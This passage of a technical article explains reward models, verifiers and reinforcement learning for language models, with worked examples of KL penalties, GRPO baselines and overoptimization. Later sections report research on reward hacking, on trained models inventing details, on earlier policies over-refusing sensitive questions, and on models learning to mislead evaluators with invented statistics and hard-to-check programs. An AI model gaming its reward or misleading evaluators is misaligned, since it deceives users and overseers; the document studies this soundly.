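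People no longer have to supply all the step labels. Some methods estimate a step's quality by sampling ways to continue from it and counting how many reach the right answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes labels from Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and uses them to train a verifier that reads ordinary prose. The verifier still only predicts whether a step is right. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes this kind of learned verifier from a program that checks each step, which needs no step labels and can't be gamed in the same way.

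### Where correctness scores fall short

Many tasks have no correct answer to train on. For example, a program can't determine which reply to a professor about a late assignment is right. *What Broke & Why* acknowledges that most open-ended helpfulness can't be verified.

Correct answers can also be useless. "Somewhere between 0 and 100 °C" is a true answer to the Everest question, and a verifier that checked only truth would have no basis for scoring it below "About 70 °C." *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about answers that are correct because they contain very little information.

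Learned verifiers make mistakes, and a search for high scores finds them. In the experiments by Cobbe and colleagues, accuracy rose as the verifier chose from more solutions, up to 400, and then fell. They suggest that larger samples contained more wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. A small verifier paired with a large solution-writing model did much better than a large verifier paired with a small one, which may mean the verifier relied on fairly coarse signs of correctness. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies can exploit step verifiers too.

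Calibration can fail when the prompts change. Suppose a verifier is calibrated on prompts that a language model answers correctly half the time, and a developer applies it to prompts that the model answers correctly only 10 percent of the time. If right and wrong answers otherwise look the same as before, the odds that an answer is correct fall to one-ninth of their previous value at every score. An answer with a score of 0.70 would be correct only 21 percent of the time.

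Even the ranking of answers can get worse on new material. Lightman and colleagues tested their verifiers on recent exams, using each one to choose from 100 solutions to every question. The step verifier beat a majority vote among the solutions on all four sets of questions. The outcome verifier did better than the vote on competition mathematics but worse in calculus, chemistry and physics. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that step verifiers typically fail to generalize to problems harder than those in the usual datasets.

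### Rewards for factual answers

Long factual answers contain many claims, so there is no single result to check. Methods that reward factuality usually split the answer into claims and look for evidence for each one. Amatya and colleagues repeated the training for five such methods, first in their original setups and then on one 8-billion-parameter language model with the same tests for all five. They could not fully reproduce any method's published results, and on the shared tests no method substantially improved on the model without this training.

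The reward formulas help explain this. In FactGRPO, the main part of the reward is S / (1 + T), where T is the number of claims and S is the number that the evidence supports. Answer A makes one true claim and earns 1/2, or 0.50. If the paragraph in answer B makes nine true claims about boiling and air pressure and one false claim about the summit, it earns 9/11, or 0.82. B therefore gets the higher reward, just as it got the higher preference score. A separate term for relevance could correct this, but Amatya and colleagues found that it contributed little.

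The FactGRPO reward also rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, and 36 percent of the trained model's biographies contained such claims. This doesn't show that the training caused them, because the other methods that produced long biographies included irrelevant claims at least as often.

Rewards designed for short questions caused different problems. FAITH's reward favors very short answers. The model trained on it had the highest precision, the share of claims with support, at 37.4 percent compared with 35.1 percent for the untrained model, but it averaged only 0.6 claims per biography. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was 17.0 percent, compared with 41.6 percent for the untrained model. Training with KnowRL's reward made biographies longer and less precise.

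These failures don't rule out better results at full scale. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, on a smaller budget than the original papers, and updated only a small set of added weights. Their measurements also depended heavily on the source used for fact-checking. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points, a larger change than any training method produced.

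### Combining the two signals

Since a preference score can miss errors and a correctness score can miss usefulness, some systems add them together. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built RewardAgent, whose reward is

λ × preference score + the sum of wᵢ × correctness signal i.

A language model first selects the checks for each prompt. One check finds the factual differences between two answers, gathers evidence about them and scores each answer 0 or 1. The other writes and runs Python code to test requirements such as a word limit. All the weights were set to 1.

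With these weights, A gets 1.2 + 1 = 2.2 and B gets 2.0 + 0 = 2.0, so the correct answer wins. If the preference scores were twice as large, B would win 4.0 to 3.4. The weights determine how much a higher preference score can make up for a factual error, and they have to be reset whenever the reward model's scale changes.

Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent on parts of RM-Bench and JudgeBench and on a new instruction-following test. Its average accuracy was 72.5 percent, compared with 56.5 percent for ArmoRM, the reward model it uses. On the chat comparisons in RM-Bench where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 34.6 to 60.2 percent. Much of the gain depended on the language model that ran the checks. With a weaker one, accuracy on JudgeBench was 52.9 percent, about the same as ArmoRM's 51.9. Using web search instead of the language model's knowledge slightly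 lowered average accuracy, perhaps because some search results were irrelevant.

The researchers also used both systems to choose preference pairs for training a 7-billion-parameter language model on its own answers. Before training, the model's accuracy on TriviaQA's factual questions was 54.8 percent. Training on ArmoRM's choices lowered it to 51.6 percent, while training on RewardAgent's raised it to 55.3 percent.

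Ma and colleagues apply the correctness signal to each sentence. Their model, TRM, first judges whether a sentence matches the supporting documents and then whether it is true. The two judgments can differ, as when a document says that *1984* was published in 1949 and an answer says it was written that year. The answer may seem well supported, but Orwell wrote the book in 1948. TRM detects errors only modestly well. Its F1 score for finding wrong sentences was 0.34, compared with 0.32 for a step verifier and 0.26 for an outcome verifier. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed errors and false alarms.

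For reinforcement learning, the researchers combined TRM's score for each sentence with a preference judgement of the whole answer. The table shows how many answers GPT-4.1 judged completely correct, and how often it judged an answer more or less useful than the untrained model's.

| Reward in training | Correct, 94 difficult search queries | Correct, 100 questions from a public dataset | More / less useful, search queries |
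|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48 | 66 | – |
| Preference only | 53 | 76 | 34 / 28 |
| TRM only | 50 | 84 | 33 / 27 |
| Both | 59 | 86 | 43 / 20 |

The combination did best on every measure, but the test sets are small, and a lead of two answers on the public questions could easily be due to chance.

Correctness can also determine whether an answer is rewarded for its other qualities. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026) rewards a solution's reasoning only if the final answer is right. A similar rule for the Everest answers would give B no reward for its fluency, however much raters liked it. This conditional reward must never be negative, though, or a correct answer that raters disliked could score below a wrong one. Raw preference scores can be negative because their zero point is arbitrary, so they would first need converting to a non-negative scale.

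### How developers mix rewards in 2026

Large developers often choose the reward according to the task. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's language models, describes using simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek has replaced reward models that return a single number with the policy, which judges answers against rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. A policy that wrongly states that water always boils at 100 °C might also accept that claim when judging an answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* notes that rubrics extend training to open-ended tasks but depend strongly on the quality of the model applying them.

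NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) on 21 kinds of task at once, including mathematics, code, chat and safety, because training on one kind at a time made the model much worse at others. Developers can also train separate specialists and then teach a single model to imitate them, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V4 and NVIDIA did for the larger of the two models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Each specialist can have its own reward, so developers don't need to put all the rewards on one scale.

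Some teams combine several rewards for the same answer. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), combining rubric scores, an overall score and code checks gave the best results during training. The test used instructions that a program can check, so it favored rewards that include code checks.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the options under controlled conditions in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on 5,000 prompts, using rewards from a program check, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, or a mix of the two. For the mix, they divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the program's 0 or 1. The table shows accuracy on 500 mathematics problems and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers.

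| Prompts and reward | Mathematics | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, program check | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |
| Half mathematics with program check, half chat with reward model | 81.0% | 46.5% |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model for both | 78.6% | 54.0% |

Training with the reward model improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training with the program check, although the reward model was never given a reference answer. The differences between the trained models on the 500 problems are small enough to be chance. On harder competition problems, the program check did slightly better, at 14.3 percent against 11.7 percent for training on chat. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may contain information about correctness.

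The reward model's advantage is much larger on open-ended answers, but another language model judged those answers. If both models give higher scores to the same features, part of the advantage may come from that overlap rather than from better answers.

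## How reinforcement learning turns scores into model behaviour

B has the highest of the Everest scores, but the scores alone don't determine how often a language model trained on them will give B. That also depends on how often the model gave each answer before training and on the strength of the KL penalty.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximizes

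average score − β × KL(π, π_ref).

KL(π, π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers y that π gives. It is zero if π equals the reference policy π_ref and positive otherwise. The number β sets how strongly moving away from π_ref is penalised.

Rafailov and colleagues, following earlier work, show that the best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, solve the formula for the score, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it, for any policy π, into

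β log Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

Suppose that the language model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before training, and that β is 1.

| Answer | Probability before | Score | e^score | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.32 | 1.66 | 0.42 |
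| B, fluent but wrong | 0.3 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 0.57 |
| C, "I don't know." | 0.2 | −1.5 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 3.92, which is Z, and dividing each product by Z gives the last column. The average score rises from 0.90 to 1.62, while the chance of a correct answer falls from 50 to 42 percent.

Without the penalty, the best policy would be to always answer B, which earns an average score of 2.0. The penalty subtracts log(1/0.3), or 1.20, from that score, leaving 0.80. This is less than the 0.90 the model gets without any training and the 1.37 it gets with the best policy under the penalty.

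Adding c to every score for the prompt multiplies each e^(r(y)/β) by e^(c/β). Z grows by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. This is the proof of Rafailov and colleagues' Lemma 2, and it means that a prompt offset has no effect on the best policy. Z also cancels when we compare two answers:

log(π*(B)/π*(A)) = log(π_ref(B)/π_ref(A)) + (r(B) − r(A))/β.

Training therefore changes the log odds between two answers by their score gap divided by β. The odds of B against A rise from 0.6 to 0.6 × e^0.8, or about 1.34.

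A becomes less likely even though its score of 1.2 is above the old average of 0.90. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) uses a property of the best policy, π*, that explains this. Under π*, the score minus β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for every answer. In this example that value is 1.37, so answers that score above 1.37 gain probability and those that score below it lose probability.

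### What the scale does

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of β.

| β | A | B | C | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | under 0.001 | 1.80 |

The same scores can make the model more or less accurate, depending on the penalty strength β. With a strong penalty, training moves probability from C to both A and B, which slightly raises the chance of a correct answer. With a weaker penalty, C has little probability left, so training moves probability from A to B and the chance of a correct answer falls.

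Halving β has the same effect as doubling all the scores. Since reward models' scores differ in scale, a β that worked with one model may be far too weak or too strong with another.

### Baselines remove the offset

Z is a sum over every possible answer, which is infeasible to compute, so developers approach the best policy step by step. In the basic method, policy gradient, the policy generates an answer, and training makes that answer more likely in proportion to its score, or less likely if the score is negative.

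Prompt offsets don't change the average of these updates, but they can make them very noisy. For a simple policy with one adjustable number per answer, trained without a KL penalty, the average update to A's number at the start of training is 0.15. If we subtract 10 from every score, the average is still 0.15, but every sampled answer now gets a large push downwards, and the standard deviation of a single update is 4.6. Subtracting the average score first reduces the standard deviation to 0.6. Without that subtraction, the shifted scores would need about 57 times as many samples to estimate the average update equally precisely.

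The number that training subtracts is the baseline, and the score minus the baseline is the advantage. *BASIS* (2026) notes that, under suitable conditions, the least noisy baseline is the value function, meaning the average reward the policy can expect on that prompt. Algorithms estimate it in different ways:

- **Proximal policy optimization (PPO)** trains a second network to predict it. According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), this network is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive.
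- **Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)**, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's mean score. The DeepSeek researchers used 64 answers per question.
- **Leave-one-out methods (RLOO)** subtract the mean score of the other answers in the group.

Rafailov and colleagues mention a fourth option from earlier work, which is to subtract the score of an answer written by a person.

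In a group of three answers, A, B and C, the mean score is 0.57 and A's advantage over that mean is 0.63. The mean of B and C alone is 0.25, so A's leave-one-out advantage is 0.95. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the first advantage is always (G − 1)/G times the second for a group of G answers, which is two-thirds here. This factor is the same for every answer in the group, so a different learning rate can make up for it.

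Both methods remove any prompt offset exactly. *DeepSeekMath* remarks that comparing answers within a group suits reward models because they are also trained on comparisons between answers to the same question.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. For A, B and C this gives 0.42, 0.96 and −1.38. If all three scores were a hundred times smaller, the result would be the same. The division preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between scores within a group but removes their absolute sizes, which the Bradley–Terry model relates to raters' choices.

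This is clearest with groups of two, where the higher-scored answer always has an advantage of 1 and the other −1, as Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* Suppose the policy chooses only between A and B, starts with the same 5 to 3 ratio as before, and has a β of 0.04, the default that Vojnovic and Yun cite for a Hugging Face training library. B's score is higher by only 0.008, so the reward model predicts that 50.2 percent of raters would choose it. The best policy under the ordinary objective would give B 42 percent of the time. Under Vojnovic and Yun's analysis, GRPO with groups of two settles at about 98 percent, and would do so for any other positive gap. GRPO also measures the distance from the reference policy differently, but the division makes the size of the gap irrelevant.

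A gap of 0.008 may be only noise in the reward model. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that the division magnifies such differences when a group's scores are close. In its experiments with a Bradley–Terry-style reward, leaving out the division raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.7 to 52.6 percent, with GPT-4o as the judge. The division made little difference in mathematics, where the reward was a reliable 0 or 1.

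*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a problem with a recommender system whose reward is the share of people who named a recommended item. In the worst case, one list in a group matches an item that 1 of 40 people named and the other lists match nothing. That list then gets the same advantage as if all 40 people had named the item. One model's training diverged with this reward, but another model trained normally after the researchers added a control on length.

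Bay and Yearick derive the exact effect of the division when rewards are 0 or 1. If k of G answers are correct, the size of the update is √(k(G − k))/G with the division and k(G − k)/G² without it.

| Correct answers out of 8 | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

The division therefore gives relatively more weight to prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) adds that this weight depends on the current policy and on which answers it happened to sample, so GRPO's average update generally doesn't follow the original objective.

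The last row means that a group produces no update when its answers are all right or all wrong. Bay and Yearick estimate that this would happen to 44 percent of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 problems. A reward model almost never gives two different answers exactly the same score, so a group of eight equally good answers still produces a full-size update, and the small differences in score determine its direction.

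Balashankar and colleagues replace each score with a rank, which is the share of the reference policy's answers that score lower, with ties counting as half. The ranks are 0.45 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.10 for C. Ranks also discard the size of the gaps between scores, but because they lie between 0 and 1, training can't change the log odds between two answers by more than 1/β. With β = 1, the trained policy gives A 46 percent of the time and B 41 percent. Balashankar and colleagues report that using ranks reduced reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors.

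### Why the spread of scores sets the pace

Without the division, a policy learns slowly if the answers it usually gives have nearly equal scores. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure the spread of these scores with reward variance, the variance of the scores of a policy's answers to one prompt. It equals half the average squared score gap between two independently sampled answers, so prompt offsets don't affect it. The signal weakens as training succeeds. For the Everest prompt, reward variance falls from 1.56 before training to 0.27 under the trained policy with β = 1, because most answers are then A or B.

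Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the time policy gradient needs to raise the average reward by a given amount. The limit is proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. If V is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The limit applies whether the reward being raised is the reward model's score or any other measure of quality.

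This limit doesn't depend on how accurately the reward model ranks answers. A reward model could put every pair of answers in the right order and still give the likely ones such similar scores that training makes little progress. Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a model can be slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores a single good answer much higher than the rest. But best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

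To test this, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several reward models, using ArmoRM's score as a stand-in for human judgement. They made one reward model perfectly accurate by keeping ArmoRM's ranking of answers but shrinking the gaps between scores. On a common scale, its scores had a variance of 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had variances of 0.31 to 0.63, but ranked only 59 to 66 percent of the language model's own answer pairs correctly. Training with the perfectly accurate model raised the ArmoRM score much more slowly than training with less accurate ones.

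After one pass through the prompts, the increase in the ArmoRM score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is weak evidence about accuracy in general, because there were so few reward models and one of them was built to be accurate but slow to learn from. Razin and colleagues still consider accuracy desirable, because high variance also speeds up learning from the reward model's mistakes.

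Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may give widely spread scores to one language model's typical answers and nearly identical scores to another's, so the best reward model for training differs between language models.

### Where offsets still matter

Lemma 2 describes the best policy under an ideal objective. In practice, a prompt offset can affect training in several ways.

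**Shared baselines.** REINFORCE++ subtracts the average score of a whole batch of prompts from each answer's score. *BASIS* warns that this average may be a poor estimate for any single prompt. Suppose a batch contains the Everest prompt, with an average score of 0.9, and a limerick prompt, with an average of 5.9. The shared baseline is 3.4, so every Everest answer has a negative advantage and nearly every limerick is likely to have a positive one. The effects of this mismatch cancel on average, but they add noise to training.

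The effects of a leftover offset no longer cancel if the answers come from an earlier version of the policy, which is common because generating new answers is slow. Cao and colleagues show that changing the baseline by a constant then changes what the policy learns. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline adds a term that makes the policy imitate the older version. A leftover offset acts like a change in the baseline. In the batch above, the policy would learn to imitate the old limericks, good and bad, and move away from all the old Everest answers, including the correct one.

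**Thresholds and clipping.** *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes a method that never lets the baseline fall below a minimum acceptable reward. If this minimum is 0, the Everest group's baseline is its mean of 0.57, and A and B have positive advantages. If all the scores are 10 lower, the baseline is 0 and all three advantages are negative. Clipping can do more harm, because if a developer limits scores to the range from −5 to 5, all three lowered scores become −5 and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

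**Combined rewards.** When training adds two rewards for every answer, a constant offset in either one cancels out, but an offset can change which answer wins if the rewards are multiplied. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* multiplies a quality score by a measure of how different an answer is from the others in its group. Suppose answer A has a quality score of 1.2 and a multiplier of 1, while answer B has a score of 2.0 and a multiplier of 0.5. A wins by 1.2 to 1.0. If both quality scores were 10 lower, the products would be −8.8 and −4.0, and B would win because halving a negative number raises it.

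### Reading a trained model's probabilities

After preference training, the probability a language model gives to an answer depends partly on the answer's popularity with raters, so it can't be read as the model's confidence that the answer is true. With β = 1, the formula for the best policy multiplies each answer's probability before training by the share of raters expected to pick that answer as the best of the three, then rescales the results. For A, B and C, those shares are 30, 68 and 2 percent. Bayes' rule has the same form, but it multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence, where this formula uses the answer's popularity.

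The prior doesn't measure truth either. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. They write that a language model should know about it but shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers on the subject. A model that has learned only to predict text may well do so.

The trained model would answer B about 57 times if asked about Everest a hundred times. It has learned nothing about air pressure, though the increase in B answers could look like growing conviction. Its admissions of ignorance have also dropped from 20 percent of answers to 1 percent without any gain in knowledge. The 57 percent alone doesn't show what raters liked, because a model that already gave B 57 percent of the time would still do so after training on three equal scores.

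Anyone who has both the trained model and the reference policy can separate the two influences. The implicit reward, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), reflects only what training changed, and direct preference optimization (DPO) uses it as its score. If training reached the best policy for the Everest scores with β = 1, the implicit rewards would be −0.17 for A, 0.63 for B and −2.87 for C. These are the original scores minus 1.37, so the gaps between them are unchanged.

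DPO learns from the same preference labels as a reward model. If raters prefer a wrong answer to a correct one, DPO trains the model to give the wrong answer a higher implicit reward. If the correct answer's implicit reward is negative, that means only that training made the answer less likely.

The implicit reward can also be split up by token, but the split doesn't necessarily show which words training rewarded. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that each token's share combines the reward for that token with the change in the reward expected from the rest of the answer. Suppose B begins with "Water", A and C begin with other words, and the model always finishes each answer the same way once it has begun. Training then changes only the probability of the first word, so "Water" gets the whole 0.63 and the false "100" gets an implicit reward of zero.

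## What a rising reward shows about the trained model

Developers often plot the policy's average score over the course of reinforcement learning. If training works at all, the curve rises, because the algorithm exists to raise the score. It is easy to conclude that the model has got better, but in the Everest example the average score rose while correct answers became rarer. The conclusion depends on four conditions:

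- One unchanged reward model scored the answers from before and after training.
- Both sets of answers respond to the same prompts.
- The new answers resemble the ones the reward model learned from.
- The score tracks the property that the developer says has improved, such as accuracy.

### Comparable averages

Reward models differ in offset and scale, so replacing one can change the average score even if the policy stays the same. Developers do replace them, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic researchers retrained theirs about once a week as new comparisons came in. To compare several reward models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shifts each one's scores so that the original policy averages zero, and rescales them to fit known preference probabilities.

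A change in the mix of prompts can have the same effect. In the earlier batch of Everest and limerick prompts, the average score was 3.4. If limericks make up three-quarters of the next batch instead of half, the average rises to 4.65, although the policy hasn't changed.

Even on fixed prompts, an average score can hide uneven progress across types of request. The Anthropic researchers plotted scores separately for ordinary requests and for attempts to provoke harmful answers. Scores on the harmful requests had reached the upper end of the range in the preference data, where the reward model had seen few examples, while scores on ordinary requests were still well inside that range. Earlier policies from the project had answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated reply, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers thought they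 had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which also changes what the overall average measures.

### Two reward models from the same data

To test whether scores stay reliable as the policy changes, Anthropic researchers split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies on one model's scores and used the other only to score the results. The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, then diverged. The reward model used in training gave the higher average, and from then on part of the rise in its score came from features that the other model didn't reward.

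The researchers ran the experiment with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. When they trained policies against small reward models, the 52-billion-parameter reward model eventually gave the policies' outputs low scores.

The gap between the two scores probably understates the problem. Both halves of the data came from the same pool of crowdworkers, so both reward models could have learned the same mistakes. If crowdworkers tended to prefer long answers, for example, both scores would rise as the policy's answers grew longer. The researchers call the experiment inconclusive for this reason.

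They also found that, for much of training, the score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. Their explanation is that a small policy change of size δ changes the average score in proportion to δ, but the KL divergence in proportion to δ². In this range, the score roughly indicates how far the policy has moved, whether or not its answers have improved.

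### Overoptimization curves

Overoptimization means continuing to raise a score after the judgement it stands for has stalled or begun to fall. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Collecting human judgements throughout training is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

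The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose and then fell, following one of two formulas:

- **Best-of-n:** gold score = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, whose gold score is set to 0. The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

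Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, the peak comes at about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 would raise the proxy score but lower the gold score to 1.16. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from samples of up to 1,000 answers and confirmed that it predicted results for up to 60,000.

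Random error in the proxy explains part of the gap between the two scores. If the proxy score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and quality has three times the variance of the noise, answers that score 4 points above average are only 3 points better on average. But this kind of noise can't explain why the gold score later falls, because answers with higher proxy scores would still be better on average. The fall requires a different kind of error, such as the proxy rewarding a feature that the gold model penalizes.

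These experiments used GPT-3 models, and the gold standard was a reward model, so the curves don't directly measure human judgement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model, when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

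Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a given amount of preference data can take a policy. In their theory, the qualities of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the average gain in quality can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If pM is 10,000, the logarithm is about 9.9, so moving the policy beyond a KL divergence of 9.9 can't raise the largest possible gain, even if the score keeps rising. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise that gain by only 21 percent.

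The theory makes the simplifying assumption that comparing two answers gives no information about a third, whereas real reward models generalize. Even so, its predicted square-root-of-logarithm pattern closely fit the results when Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

### Gains without backing in current models

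Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of a rise in score is real. They trained small Qwen and Llama language models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, against reward models built from the same two families. The average of two stronger reward models served as the gold score. With both scores in units of standard deviation, the share of the gain without backing is

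1 − (gain in gold score) / (gain in training score).

By the end of training, this share was between 41 and 66 percent, depending on the pairing. In one run, it grew from 7 percent at step 50 to 39 percent at step 600. The gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, so nearly all of the later rise in the training score came without a gain in the gold score. A one-point rise in the training score can therefore reflect less improvement late in training than it does early on.

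The gold score levelled off in these runs instead of collapsing, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the gold score fell more. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty acted much like stopping training early, but warned that this might depend on their settings.

Policies trained with different reward models learned different behaviors. The researchers asked them neutral factual questions and also asked about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things. The table gives the results in percent.

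| Language model | Reward model used in training | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 41 | 10 | 83 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35 | 10 | 97 |
| Qwen | Llama | 21 | 67 | 17 |
| Llama | None | 35 | 21 | 95 |
| Llama | Qwen | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Llama | Llama | 2 | 98 | 30 |

The two reward models were trained on the same pool of preference pairs, and both were 79.8 percent accurate on held-out pairs. But training against the Qwen reward model produced models that invented details almost every time, while training against the Llama one produced models that mostly explained how to look the answer up. The score rose in both cases, so a developer couldn't have told from the reward curve alone which change to expect.

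The share of correct answers fell in all four pairings, although the gold score ended higher than it began. Both results can be true because the gold score was measured on general prompts and accuracy on separate factual questions. A developer who used either score to claim better factual accuracy would have been wrong.

### Higher approval, same correctness

A rise in human approval can be misleading in the same way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared language models on two tasks with known answers, before and after reinforcement learning. In the first, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

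The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. One was a general model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, and the other was trained to imitate people's judgements of arguments about such passages. The programming task used no learned reward model. Its reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, a check meant to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

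The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 programming students to judge the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model had produced each output. Approval rose in all three setups, but correctness barely changed.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
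|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder problems can't explain the increase. Evaluators also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the increase didn't come from less effort.

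The trained models were better at defending mistakes. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might contradict itself or cite irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent and included invented statistics that evaluators found convincing. The programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One wrong program from a trained model passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3 percent of the full set.

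Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models gave correct answers more often, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the models learned to mislead because of the flawed reward, not because of reinforcement learning in general.

Researchers dispute how far the result extends to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the experiment's code in their December 2025 reply, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it. According to the reply, the original paper's first author explained that human judges in earlier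 work hadn't seen the full passage either. But those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

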